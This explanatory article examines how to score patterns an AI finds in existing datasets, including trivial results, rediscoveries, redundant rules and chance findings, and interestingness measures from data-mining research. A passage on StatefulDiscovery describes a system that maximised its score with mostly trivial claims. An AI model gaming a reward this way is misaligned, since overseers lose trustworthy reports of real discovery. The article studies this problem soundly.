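# Scoring the patterns an AI finds in existing data: trivial findings, rediscoveries and false theories

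## The task: rewarding an AI for patterns in data it already has

Data-driven discovery is the search for new knowledge in existing data, such as hospital records, census returns, gene sequences or economic time series. Computer scientists have tried to automate it for decades. The name "knowledge discovery in databases" dates from a 1989 workshop. Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996), in *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, gave an often-quoted definition of it as a non-trivial process of finding patterns that are valid, novel, potentially useful and ultimately understandable.

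The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has long argued for agents that use reinforcement learning to maximise a reward for finding novel patterns. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical score (the reward) and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. He says a sequence of data has a pattern if a relatively short program can reproduce it. Large language models have made Schmidhuber's idea practical, because a single model can propose a hypothesis in plain words, write the program that tests it and interpret the output.

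### From a dataset to a score

A pattern here is a statement about how variables in a dataset are related, which anyone with the data can check by running an analysis. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) splits such a statement into variables, a relationship between them, and a context in which the relationship holds. In "among patients over 60, smokers stay longer in hospital", the variables are smoking and length of stay, the relationship is "longer", and the context is being over 60. The check can be almost any executable program that takes the statement and returns "supported" or "unsupported".

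The loop starts with a dataset, usually accompanied by a short description of its columns. The AI proposes a hypothesis, writes code for a statistical analysis, runs it in a closed computing environment and reads the result. A scoring rule turns the result into a number, and the AI proposes its next hypothesis with access to the earlier results. In a goal-driven version a person supplies the research question, while in an open-ended version the AI receives only the data and picks its own questions until it has run a set number of analyses. *AutoDS* (Majumder and Agarwal, 2025) describes a hosted, open-ended tool that lets a researcher upload a table, set the number of analyses, and inspect the hypothesis, statistics and code behind every result.

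The score can steer the search while the model stays fixed, so that promising lines of inquiry get more of the budget. It can also serve as a training reward. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, used it to train a 14-billion-parameter model. A separate language model produces the hypotheses by filling in templates, and the model being trained carries out the analysis. In one task, the model tests whether the number of flu-like cases in one age group helps to predict the number for all ages a week later. The data are weekly influenza reports from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in a table of 1,379 rows and 12 columns. A hidden checklist contains ten analysis steps, such as loading the data, fitting a model and checking its errors, and a final submission. Each accepted item earns one eleventh of the reward.

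### Why existing data attract trainers

Open scientific datasets are "abundant", according to Xu and colleagues, who built 1,686 training tasks from eleven sources, including 678 from a single public repository at the University of California, Irvine. The data are also quick to use, since nobody has to collect anything. Xu and colleagues allow each analysis 60 seconds. Laboratory work is far slower. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that physical validation still takes weeks, whatever the software.

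Most importantly, a program can do the checking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training methods that use automatic checkers instead of human raters to score a model's answers. These methods suit mathematics and coding, where a program can often check whether an answer is correct. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, most of the recent AI discoveries came from areas where results can be verified relatively quickly. Claims about a table of data seem to fit naturally among those areas.

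The weakness is that the checker tests only whether a pattern holds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that even automatic rewards "usually capture only a narrow notion of quality". In the influenza task, a positive answer was close to certain before the analysis, because patients in one age group are part of the total for all ages, and flu in one week tends to mean flu in the next. The model still gets its full reward for confirming this properly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that accepted steps show a valid analysis but do not establish a novel discovery.

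Their main test has a related limit. Training raised the model's score on DiscoveryBench, a benchmark of data-analysis problems, from 20.0% to 35.2%. But DiscoveryBench takes its problems from published papers and scores an answer by how well it matches a reference hypothesis. A high score therefore shows skill at reaching conclusions that human researchers have already reached.

### A running example

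The following example is invented, and so are all its numbers. A hospital group has a table of 20,000 admissions with 60 columns, including age, sex, blood type, smoking, medicines, diagnoses, day of admission, length of stay, the bill, any readmission and any later diagnosis of dementia. An AI searches the table and reports six patterns:

- (a) Pregnant patients are female.
- (b) Bills rise with length of stay.
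- (c) Smokers have more lung disease.
- (d) Smokers with blood type A have more lung disease.
- (e) Patients with blood type B admitted on Tuesdays are readmitted less.
- (f) Users of a certain drug develop dementia less often.

All six are associations. Two variables are associated when knowing one changes what to expect of the other. If 15% of the smokers in the table have lung disease and 5% of the other patients do, smoking and lung disease are associated. An association need not be causal. People who carry lighters also have more lung disease, but the lighters don't cause it.

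A p-value is the probability of finding an association at least as strong as the one in the sample if no association exists in the population the sample came from. Suppose that 15% of all admissions lead to a readmission, and that the table holds 290 Tuesday patients with blood type B. We would expect about 43 of them to return, but only 29 do. If blood type and weekday made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise in about 2% of samples, so p is roughly 0.02. Many fields treat anything below 0.05 as "statistically significant", and in the influenza task p was about 10⁻²⁵. A p-value is not the probability that the pattern is false, and it does not measure importance.

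Held-out data are rows that the trainer keeps out of the AI's search and uses only to test the patterns it reports. The hospital group might hold back 5,000 admissions, let the AI search the other 15,000, and then check whether each reported pattern also appears in the 5,000. This check tests whether a pattern is "valid" under the definition from Fayyad and colleagues, meaning that it holds on new data with some degree of certainty.

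Prior and posterior belief are the probabilities that an observer gives a hypothesis before and after seeing the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A doctor who gives (f) a 10% chance has prior odds of 1 to 9. If the table's figures are nine times more likely if (f) is true than if it is false, the odds become even and the posterior is 50%. The same doctor is nearly certain of (a) before seeing the table and remains so afterward.

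### How a true report can disappoint

Patterns (a) and (b) are trivial. A trivial pattern is true, but it follows from definitions, from how the data were made, or from facts that any informed person already knows. Pattern (a) follows from what pregnancy is, and (b) follows from the hospital charging by the day. Real searches produce many trivial patterns. Freitas (2006), in *Are We Really Discovering “Interesting” Knowledge From Data?*, cites a search of census data that found very accurate rules such as "men don't give birth" and "five years olds don't work".

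Pattern (c) is a rediscovery, meaning a true and non-trivial pattern that someone had already found, whether or not the AI knew of it. Such patterns can come to seem trivial over time. The link between smoking and lung disease is now so familiar that a strict reader could group (c) with (a) and (b). It counts as a rediscovery here because no definition or billing rule makes it true, and epidemiologists once had to establish it from patient data.

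Pattern (d) is redundant because it adds nothing to (c). If smokers with blood type A have lung disease at the same 15% rate as all smokers, the blood type condition is irrelevant. In other cases, an added condition can reverse the prediction. Freitas describes a study of car accidents in which people wearing seat belts generally escaped injury, but children wearing them were injured. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the longer rule with the simpler one, because testing the longer rule alone does not show whether the added condition matters.

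Pattern (e) is a chance finding that appears in the sample but not in the population it was drawn from. Sixty columns form 1,770 pairs. Even if no pair had a real association, about 88 would pass a significance threshold of 0.05, and combinations such as a blood type with a weekday add many more candidates. The natural remedy is to test the patterns on held-out data, where (e) would probably fail but (a) to (d) would pass.

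Pattern (f) is the possible discovery. Even if it reappears in the held-out rows and nobody has reported it before, the AI may describe it correctly but explain it with a false theory. The AI may say that the drug protects the brain, but perhaps doctors avoid prescribing it to patients whose memory has begun to fail, or perhaps its users were healthier to begin with. Each explanation predicts the same lower rate of dementia, even in the held-out rows, because the same doctors treated those patients. An AI that can run experiments could test these explanations against each other. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) studies agents that choose new experiments, within a fixed budget, to recover a hidden mechanism. An AI confined to the hospital's table cannot give the drug to half the patients and compare the results.

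A reward of one point for every pattern with p below 0.05 would pay the same for all six.

### How often a supported pattern is worth having

Freitas cites one search that produced 29,050 rules, of which the user found 220 interesting or unexpected, less than 1%. In another study he cites, senior doctors judged some rules novel even though the rules held in only 40 to 60% of the cases they covered, so a rule doesn't need high accuracy to seem novel. Malley and Moore (2014) complain more generally in *Innovation is often unnerving* that accuracy and p-values dominate biological data mining but convey only a fraction of what matters about a model.

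Language-model agents show the same split. In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) gave several systems 40 real-data tasks with no research question and a budget of 40 code runs per task. A language model then scored every claim from 1 to 5 on "evidential support", which is how well the analysis backs the claim, and on "discovery value", which is how much non-trivial understanding the claim adds beyond a simple first look at the data. A plain coding agent made 381 claims, of which 47 scored 4 or more on both scales. The system with the highest average support, 4.78, had the lowest average value, 1.44. It repeatedly altered analysis programs and scored the results. Although that score included a mark for non-triviality from another language model, 74 of the system's 351 claims merely reported that data were available or in the right format, and 189 of the remaining 277 were simple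 pairwise associations or summaries.

These marks deserve some trust, since the judge's value scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the average of two human experts' scores. But the judge compared claims with a first look at the same table, not with the scientific literature, so a rediscovery that takes some analysis to find could still earn full marks.

### New to whom?

Fayyad and colleagues wanted patterns to be novel "at least to the system, and preferably to the user". A third standard, the one that matters for science, is that nobody has found the pattern before. Pattern (f) might be new to the hospital's managers but not to the model, whose training data could have included a medical journal article reporting it. It might also be new to the model but already known to specialists.

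Course notes from the University of Regina, restating a survey by Liqiang Geng and H. J. Hamilton, define a pattern as novel to a person who did not know it and could not infer it from other known patterns. No data-mining system has a record of everything its user knows, so none can measure novelty directly. A novel pattern need not be surprising, which the notes define as contradicting what the person believed. Interest also varies from person to person. Silberschatz (1995) gives the example of irregularities in securities trading, which matter a great deal to the officials who police the market and very little to a homeless person in New York.

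It is easier to test whether a finding is new to the model than whether it is new to humanity, because a trainer can question the model before showing it the data. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use the model's knowledge as a proxy for humanity's. They call this a simplifying assumption and expect the gap between the two to shrink as models improve, but it still exists. Three findings from *Kosmos* (2025), an AI system for data analysis, matched preprinted or unpublished manuscripts that it had not accessed during its run.

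A dispute from autumn 2026 involves all three senses. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported Anthropic's announcement that its AI agents had discovered an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an expert at the University of Copenhagen replied that the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If the expert is right about the match, the pattern was new to Anthropic's biologists and to nearly everyone else, but not to humanity. Whether it was new to the model depends on what had reached Claude. The Copenhagen work was unpublished, so a literature search would have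 missed it.

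## Why the strongest patterns are usually trivial

Search programs usually rank patterns by strength, meaning how far the data depart from what we would see if the variables were unrelated. Trivial patterns tend to rank highest for several reasons, most of which apply to modern AI agents as much as to the data-mining programs of the 1990s.

### Definitions and bookkeeping

Tables often record the same information more than once. If the hospital's table has a discharge date, subtracting the admission date gives the length of stay, and the bill is the sum of the daily charges. Such rules have no exceptions apart from recording errors, whereas rules about causes nearly always have many. In the running example, 85% of the smokers have no lung disease.

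In 1997 Sergey Brin, Rajeev Motwani, Jeffrey Ullman and Shalom Tsur proposed "conviction", a measure of how rarely a rule fails. Sridhar (2000), in slides on *Dynamic Itemset Counting and Implication Rules For Market Basket Data*, gives the formula for a rule "if A, then B":

conviction = P(A) × P(not B) / P(A and not B)

Conviction is how often A would occur without B if the two were unrelated, divided by how often A actually occurs without B. Suppose a quarter of the hospital's patients smoke, and lung disease affects 15% of smokers and 7.5% of all patients. The rule "smokers have lung disease" then has a conviction of 0.925/0.85, or about 1.09. For "pregnant patients are female", the denominator is zero, so conviction is infinite. Brin and his three co-authors tried their methods on census data and found the rules Freitas cites about men not giving birth and five-year-olds not working.

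Other measures have this problem to different degrees. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) defines lift as the probability of A and B together, divided by what it would be if they were independent. Lift can't exceed one divided by the overall frequency of B. If 55% of the patients are female, the pregnancy rule has a lift of only 1.8, just below the smoking rule's 2. But a bookkeeping rule can still have a higher lift than the smoking rule if its outcome is rare. If 4% of admissions have a delivery-room charge, and every patient with the procedure code for a delivery has that charge, the rule linking the code to the charge has a lift of 25.

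Confidence, the share of cases with A that also have B, is high when B is common. Brin, Motwani and Silverstein (1997), in *Beyond Market Baskets*, imagine a shop where 90% of customers buy coffee, 25% buy tea and 20% buy both. The rule "tea buyers buy coffee" has a confidence of 80%, even though tea buyers are less likely than other customers to buy coffee. Hämäläinen and Webb report that the top-ranked results of a conventional search for frequent, high-confidence rules on a standard test dataset included 197,183,686 rules whose condition made the outcome less likely.

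Brin and colleagues preferred the chi-squared statistic. For each combination of values, it squares the gap between the actual count and the count expected if the variables were unrelated, then divides by the expected count. The statistic is the sum of these results. They applied it to 30,370 census records with ten yes-or-no columns, which form 45 pairs. The highest value, 18,505, linked birth in the United States to US citizenship. The next two linked speaking English as a native language to birthplace and to citizenship. The seventh-highest came from a pattern the researchers had created themselves by merging several census answers into a column meaning "male, or fewer than three children", which every male satisfies by definition. The top result of their search of 91 news articles about Africa was similarly trivial, linking the words "Nelson" and "Mandela".

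They suggested discarding pairs with very high values because these are probably too obvious to be interesting. That would have removed the obvious pairs from the census list, but it would also discard any strong relationship that nobody had noticed, and the table alone cannot show which relationships are already known. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin argued in the mid-1990s that objective measures, which a program calculates from the data, should be combined with subjective ones, which take account of what the user believes. Geng and Hamilton's survey later listed nine criteria for an interesting pattern, of which two, novelty and surprise, depended on the user's knowledge.

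### Large samples

Statistical significance is an even weaker filter in a large table. For two yes-or-no columns, chi-squared equals the number of records multiplied by the square of the correlation between the columns, and a value of 3.84 passes the 0.05 threshold. With 30,370 records, a correlation of about 0.011 passes, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the census data of Brin and colleagues, 38 of the 45 pairs of columns passed. Sex and being a householder passed with a value of 12.4, even though the shares of householders were similar, at 42% of males and 40% of females.

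The same arithmetic applies to the hospital. Suppose the AI splits the admissions into two equal groups, each with a readmission rate near 15%. With 200 admissions in total, the rates must differ by about ten percentage points to be statistically significant. With 20,000, a difference of one point is enough, and with two million, a tenth of a point is enough.

Differences that small are everywhere, because age, income and place of residence affect so many things that few columns about the same people are completely unrelated. These differences are also real, so a larger sample makes them easier to detect, even as it eliminates chance findings, and held-out data will tend to confirm them. A trainer can require a minimum effect size, but the higher the minimum, the larger the share of surviving patterns that only reflect definitions and bookkeeping. Most worthwhile findings are stronger than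 the faint associations and weaker than the perfect ones, and neither a p-value nor a measure of strength singles them out.

### Data that already contain a question

People usually assemble a dataset for a purpose. The sociologist Matthew Salganik writes in *Bit by Bit*, quoted in Stoyanovich's course slides, that someone designed even "found" data for some purpose. The hospital's table has a column for the bill because the hospital wants to be paid. A research dataset has columns for the things its makers suspected would matter, and it often has enough cases to detect them. Its strongest non-trivial pattern is therefore likely to be the one they were looking for, and they have probably published it.

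An experiment in the technical report on *Kosmos* illustrates this. Researchers had collected chemical measurements from the brains of 17 mice to learn how cooling protects the brain from injury. Some mice had cooled after the researchers activated certain neurons, others had stayed warm after the same activation, and the rest were controls. Kosmos received these measurements and was asked to find the chemical changes that might explain the protection. It concluded, as the researchers had, that the main change was in the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of its top 15 substances matched theirs, and its estimates of how much the top 15 had changed were almost identical.

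This is good evidence that Kosmos can carry out a competent analysis without seeing the answer, since the manuscript was unpublished at the time. It is weaker evidence that Kosmos can find something new, because humans had already chosen the question, the comparison groups and the measurements, which left far fewer possible answers.

### Models propose what they have read

The older programs tested every combination of columns, whereas a language model chooses which ones to test. Because it learned to predict text, the hypotheses it is most likely to write resemble those in its training data. Given columns for smoking and lung disease, it will probably propose a link between them early on. This saves a lot of computing, since the model needn't test pairs such as blood type and weekday, but it also directs the search towards questions that researchers have already studied.

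Access to the literature can strengthen this tendency. In the mouse experiment, Kosmos first detected the nucleotide changes and then searched for papers. It found that cells are known to recycle nucleotides to save energy when they are cold or short of oxygen, which reinforced its hypothesis. Checking the literature is sensible scientific practice, but an equally good unpublished explanation would have had no such support.

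A trainer could replace the column names with codes so that the model can't recognise smoking or lung disease. But then the model also couldn't use its background knowledge to choose reasonable tests and interpret their results.

### One fact, many rules

A single known fact can fill a ranking with variants of itself. "Smokers have more lung disease" uses two of the hospital's 60 columns. If each of the other 58 columns offers one condition, adding one condition produces 58 variants, such as pattern (d) with its blood type, and adding two from different columns produces 58 × 57 / 2 = 1,653. If each column offered two conditions, such as "male" and "female", there would be 116 variants with one added condition and 6,612 with two.

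Nearly all the variants are true, because smoking harms the lungs of men and women, people of every blood type, and patients who arrive on any day of the week. Most are also statistically significant. For example, two conditions that each halve the table leave 5,000 admissions. If 1,250 of those patients smoke, the gap between 15% for smokers and 5% for non-smokers is still about nine times the typical chance variation. Rewarding each supported pattern would therefore reward one fact up to 1,712 times, counting the original rule, and testing the patterns on held-out data would do little to reduce that number.

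In the late 1990s Shah, Lakshmanan and colleagues, in *Interestingness and Pruning of Mined Patterns*, measured how much of this repetition a real search produces. They mined two census datasets and then removed rules in three steps:

| Search | Rules found | Longer version of another rule | Narrower condition, same prediction | Interchangeable conditions | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First census, causes and effects | 125 | 83 | 10 | 25 | 7 |
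| Second census, positive rules | 277 | 107 | 83 | 82 | 5 |
| Second census, causes and effects | 893 | 343 | 226 | 310 | 14 |
| First census, all associations | 1,131 | 390 | 86 | 554 | 101 |

The program first compares each rule with any shorter version. In one example, 67% of people who drive alone are not veterans, and the figure is 72% for those who were also born in the United States. The program treats differences below six percentage points as unimportant, so it drops the longer rule, the one that includes birthplace. Next it looks for pairs of conditions where the first nearly always implies the second, but not the reverse. If both predict the same outcome about equally well, it drops the rule with the narrower condition.

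Finally, it finds pairs of conditions that nearly always occur together and drops the rules for both, because the data can't show which condition matters. Dropping both is risky. If the hospital's table recorded smoking in one column and nicotine dependence in another, and the two nearly always agreed, the program would lose the link with lung disease entirely. Keeping one rule from each pair would be safer.

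Someone also has to set the six-point tolerance for each dataset by judging what matters. Hämäläinen and Webb describe a more principled test of whether the longer rule predicts significantly better than the shorter one. In a very large table, though, even trivial improvements pass that test.

Some rules are redundant because they follow arithmetically from simpler ones. If all pregnant patients are female, we know without counting that all pregnant smokers are too. In *Mining Non-Derivable Association Rules*, Goethals and Muhonen calculate the highest and lowest confidence a rule could have, given the frequencies of simpler combinations. When the two limits are equal, the rule adds no information, which was true of 99% to 99.99% of the rules in four test datasets. After they also removed rules whose confidence they could derive to within half a percentage point, at most 0.04% remained. The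 share of redundant rules may be lower in hospital records, because the test datasets included chess positions and descriptions of mushrooms, whose rigid structure makes one feature a good predictor of many others.

Pruning cannot remove a trivial pattern that has no shorter version, such as "Pregnant patients are female". Removing such patterns takes knowledge from outside the table. Meininger and Chan use a semantic network, a map of concepts and the relations between them, to pick out trivial rules and to sort the others by whether they are known and whether they are correct.

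### Kosmos

Edison Scientific, which grew out of the research organisation FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks in parallel, each a data analysis or a literature search. It adds summaries of the results to a shared store, its "world model", and uses this to choose the next tasks. A run can last 12 hours. According to the technical report on *Kosmos*, the average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes three or four reports, in which each statement cites an analysis or a publication.

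Edison gave scientists 102 statements from three reports, without the code or papers behind them, and the scientists judged 79.4% accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 82.1% for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% for interpretations that combined the two. These percentages fit 47 correct statements out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19, so the lowest rate comes from a small sample.

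A statement passed if the scientist could reproduce it or find support for it in the literature. Trivial patterns and rediscoveries pass such a test easily, and a published source is even a sign that a statement isn't new. An original theory would appear among the interpretations, and about two in five of those were wrong.

Edison also presented seven discoveries that it selected from work with academic partners. Three reproduce human findings. One of these is the result on cooled mouse brains. In the other two, Kosmos found that humidity during heating affects the efficiency of a type of solar cell most, and it identified mathematical rules that describe the connections between neurons in several species. A preprint with those rules had appeared before the training cutoff of the models inside Kosmos. Kosmos did not open it during the run, but the models may have learned its contents in training,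 so this case doesn't show whether Kosmos discovered the rules or recalled them.

The announcement of *Kosmos* describes the other four as new contributions:

- Statistical evidence that high blood levels of an enzyme, SOD2, may reduce scarring of the heart muscle in humans. Researchers had already documented the enzyme's role in mice.
- A proposed mechanism by which a genetic variant may lower the risk of type 2 diabetes.
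- A method for working out the order of the molecular events that lead to a build-up of the protein tau in Alzheimer's disease.
- A fall with age in the activity of certain genes, in the neurons where tau first accumulates. This might lead immune cells to destroy those neurons. A separate dataset from human patients showed a similar decline.

The technical report classifies the results on SOD2 and diabetes as new support for existing discoveries. It describes only the last item as a discovery that human researchers had not already made. The four are still useful contributions, and seven academic groups rated the valuable findings from their own runs as moderately to completely novel. But these are selected successes, so they don't show how often Kosmos succeeds.

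The announcement of *Kosmos* says that the system often chases "statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings", and that longer runs are more likely to go astray. Its developers often run it several times on the same objective to sample different lines of research. They do not report what share of its findings are irrelevant, which is the number a trainer would most want to know.

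### When an obvious pattern is useful

A filter that removed everything obvious would remove some useful results. If 2% of the hospital's pregnant patients are recorded as male, a few may be transgender men, but many of the entries are probably errors, and anyone using the table should check before trusting its other columns. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin distinguished "hard" beliefs, which no new evidence should change, from "soft" ones. When data contradict a hard belief, the most likely explanation is an error in the data. Kosmos began its mouse analysis with similar checks, confirming that the groups were similar in size and that measurements within each group were reasonably consistent. These checks matter mainly when they fail, so a trainer could require them without rewarding each one as a discovery.

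A dull-looking result can also contradict a common belief. Brin and colleagues expected immigrants to have larger families, but found no significant association between their family-size column and either citizenship or birthplace. The chi-squared values were 1.6 and 1.7, among the lowest of the 45 pairs, so a ranking by strength would have put the most surprising result in the table near the bottom. They were cautious about this finding because the column combined all males with women who had fewer than three children. Native language, another rough marker of immigration, was associated with family size, but in the opposite direction from the common belief. Women with three or more children made up 10% of native English speakers and 7% of everyone else, a difference that age could explain.

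## Comparing a pattern with a model of what is known

The absence of a link between immigration and family size was surprising only because people believed there was one. Ranking patterns by strength cannot reflect such beliefs, because it compares the data with an imaginary table whose columns are unrelated. Since the mid-1990s, data-mining researchers have tried to replace that table with one that reflects everything already known and nothing else. A pattern scores well if it would be unlikely in such a table. The methods differ mainly in how much knowledge they can account for at once.

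### Testing a rule against a simpler one

A redundancy test takes one known rule into account. It keeps a version of that rule with an added condition only if the condition changes the outcome rate beyond what the simpler rule predicts. Hämäläinen and Webb describe a standard version, which tests whether the added condition is associated with the outcome among the cases that the simpler rule covers.

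Take patterns (c) and (d). Of the hospital's 5,000 smokers, 750 (15%) have lung disease. Suppose 2,000 of the smokers have blood type A, and 306 of these (15.3%) have lung disease. Pattern (d) looks impressive when compared with the whole table. Lung disease affects 7.5% of all patients, so we would expect about 150 cases in an ordinary group of 2,000. The excess of about 156 cases is more than 13 times the typical chance variation.

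Among smokers alone, we would expect 15% of 2,000, or 300 cases, if blood type made no difference. Fisher's exact test considers every way of distributing the 750 cases among the 5,000 smokers and calculates the share in which at least 306 fall in the blood type A group:

p = sum over k from 306 to 750 of C(2000, k) × C(3000, 750 − k) / C(5000, 750)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result is about 0.33, so the test drops pattern (d). It would have kept the pattern with about 321 cases or more, or with the same rates in a table a hundred times larger. Now suppose 500 of the 2,000 smokers over 60 have lung disease. That is 25%, far above the expected 15%, so the test keeps "smokers over 60 have more lung disease" as an addition to (c).

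An added condition can matter even if it has no association with the outcome on its own. In an invented table of 1,000 patients from Hämäläinen and Webb, heart disease affects 30% of all patients, 30% of those under stress, 40% of smokers and 50% of smokers under stress. Adding stress to the smoking rule therefore raises the rate from 40% to 50%, while adding coffee drinking leaves it at 40%. A search that discarded every column not associated with heart disease on its own would miss the combination of smoking and stress.

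Two reasonable versions of the test can also disagree. In another example from Hämäläinen and Webb, 50 of 100 cases have the outcome. The shorter rule covers 60 cases, including all 50 with the outcome, and the longer rule covers 30 cases, all of which have it. The longer rule is a clear improvement for someone who wants reliable predictions, with a p-value of 0.0004. But it is redundant for someone who wants to know what separates cases with the outcome from cases without it, because it misses 20 of the 50 that the shorter rule covers. A trainer has to choose between these aims before using the test in a reward.

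A known rule can account for a new one without being a shorter version of it. Suppose the AI reports that patients with a prescription for nicotine patches have more lung disease. The trainer can check the association separately among smokers and non-smokers. If it disappears in both groups, smoking accounts for it, and Hämäläinen and Webb would call the association specious. This check can mislead because an association also disappears when the known factor is a step by which one thing causes the other. For example, if smoking harmed the lungs only through tar, and the table recorded tar, the association between smoking and lung disease would look specious because it would disappear among patients with equal amounts of tar.

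### Shuffling the data around known patterns

Several known facts together can imply a pattern that none of them implies alone. In *Tell Me Something I Don't Know*, Hanhijärvi, Ojala and colleagues (2009) devised a test that accounts for many known patterns at once. It makes random copies of a data table, preserving the known patterns and scrambling everything else. If a new pattern is about as strong in the copies as in the real table, the known patterns already explain it.

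For a table of ones and zeros, such as which species occur at which sites, the procedure is as follows:

1. Measure the new pattern in the real table, for example by counting the sites where two species occur together.
2. Copy the table. Pick two rows and two columns such that the first row has a one only in the first of these columns and the second row only in the second. Exchange the ones and zeros. Every row and column keeps its total.
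3. Check each exchange against the known patterns before accepting it. If it would move the counts of known combinations further from their true values by one in total, accept it with a probability of only 1.8%. If the known pattern is a grouping of the rows into clusters, exchange values only between rows in the same cluster.
4. Continue until further exchanges no longer take the copy further from the original. Make 1,000 copies in this way.
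5. Count the copies in which the new pattern is at least as strong as in the real table. The p-value is this count plus one, divided by 1,001.

The method preserves the counts of known combinations only approximately because preserving them exactly is too hard. Hanhijärvi and colleagues prove that a method that could do this quickly in every case could also be used to quickly solve problems that computer scientists generally believe have no fast solution.

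A toy table of nine rows and eight columns, labelled A to H, illustrates the method. With only the row and column totals preserved, six combinations of columns were significant: AB, BH, ABC, ABH, BCH and ABCH. With the counts of AB and BH also preserved, none of the four larger combinations remained significant. Dividing the rows into two clusters of similar rows gave a p-value of 0.011 when only the totals were preserved, but 0.096 when AB and BH were added. Preserving the clusters instead left none of the six combinations significant, so the clusters and the combinations largely described the same structure.

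The result was more lopsided on real data, a record of which of 139 fossil mammals turned up at 124 excavation sites. When the researchers preserved only the totals, nearly 700 of the 9,591 pairs of species occurred together significantly often. When they grouped the sites into three clusters and preserved those too, no pair remained significant. But when they preserved the 40 most significant combinations of two or three species instead, the clustering was still significant. A score that rewarded each significant pair would have counted nearly 700 findings for what is largely one fact, that the sites fall into three groups.

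The clusters explained less in a second dataset, which records the courses that 2,405 computer science students took. Preserving 20 clusters of students reduced the number of significant pairs of courses from roughly 380 to fewer than 60. One pair that remained significant was a reading course and an oral test in English. These courses don't belong to a particular study programme, so a clustering that mostly reflects computer science courses does not account for the pair.

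In a further experiment, the researchers repeatedly added the most significant combination to the known patterns and tested the rest again. The number of significant combinations almost always fell over ten rounds. But new knowledge can also make a pattern more surprising. Two courses, one on models of computing and one on basic computer use, were not a significant pair when the researchers preserved only the totals, but became one after they preserved certain other pairs. This is probably because different kinds of students usually take the two courses, so once those other pairs are known, fewer students would be expected to take both.

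The hospital's table needs a different kind of shuffling. Hämäläinen and Webb point out that exchanging values between columns makes sense only if the columns record the same sort of thing, such as the presence of a species. Exchanging "female" with "readmitted" would be meaningless. The trainer can shuffle blood types separately among smokers and non-smokers. This preserves (c) but breaks any further link between blood type and lung disease. In about a third of the copies, at least 306 smokers with blood type A will have lung disease. This matches the earlier p-value because Fisher's test calculates exactly the probability that this shuffling estimates. For pattern (a), the trainer can shuffle the pregnancy column among female patients only. All pregnant patients are then female in every copy, so the p-value is 1 and the pattern gets no credit.

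Shuffling is slow, however. Making one shuffled copy of the course data while preserving known combinations took 5.2 seconds on a computer of the time, so making 1,000 would take almost an hour and a half. With 1,000 copies, the p-value also can't fall below 1/1,001, so the method can't rank the most surprising patterns against each other.

### Measuring surprise in bits

De Bie (2011), in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Data Mining*, replaced the shuffled copies with an explicit background distribution. This distribution gives a probability to every table the data could turn out to be, and represents the beliefs of a person who has not yet seen the data. Nobody can write down all these probabilities, because even if the hospital's 60 columns held only yes-or-no answers, 20,000 rows would allow 2^1,200,000 tables. The person instead states a few expectations, such as "a quarter of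 patients smoke".

Many distributions fit any short list of expectations. De Bie chooses the one with the highest entropy:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) × log₂ P(x), summed over all possible tables x

Entropy measures uncertainty, and it is highest when every table is equally likely. Among the distributions that fit the person's stated beliefs, choosing any but the one with maximum entropy would add knowledge that the person never stated. De Bie also argues for the maximum-entropy distribution from the worst case. Every distribution defines a code that gives likely tables short descriptions. The average description length that the person expects from a code depends on their full beliefs, which could be any that are consistent with the stated ones. The maximum-entropy code makes the largest of these possible averages as small as it can be.

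A pattern's score is then the amount of information it conveys, relative to the effort of taking it in:

information content = −log₂ P(pattern)

score = information content / description length

Each halving of the probability adds one bit of information. A pattern with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, has 30 bits of information. If describing it takes 10 bits, it scores 30/10 = 3. "Pregnant patients are female" has a probability of almost 1 for anyone who knows what pregnancy is. Since −log₂ 1 is 0, this pattern scores about 0, however short its description.

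The same calculation gives redundant patterns low scores. Suppose the background contains only the overall frequencies of smoking, lung disease and blood type A (40%). The maximum-entropy distribution then treats these columns as independent, and we would expect 150 smokers with both blood type A and lung disease. Finding at least 306 is so unlikely that pattern (d) carries about 95 bits. Once pattern (c) is in the background, the expected number rises to 300 and (d) carries only about 1.4 bits.

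De Bie's method updates the background whenever it reports a pattern. It gives probability zero to all tables in which the pattern is false and divides the probabilities of the others by P(pattern), so that they again add up to 1. The pattern and everything that follows from it then have a probability of 1, so the AI scores nothing for reporting them later. A language model's beliefs can also change after each discovery, but in De Bie's method the beliefs are explicit numbers that anyone can inspect.

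Dividing by the description length favors short rules. *Subjectively Interesting Subgroup Discovery on Real-valued Targets* (Lijffijt, Kang and colleagues, 2017) defines this length as a fixed term plus a term for each condition. If both terms were 5 bits, a rule with one condition would have a length of 10 bits and a rule with two would have a length of 15. A one-condition rule with 30 bits of information would score 30/10 = 3, so adding a second condition would improve the score only if it raised the information above 45 bits. Both terms are chosen, and changing their ratio can change the ranking.

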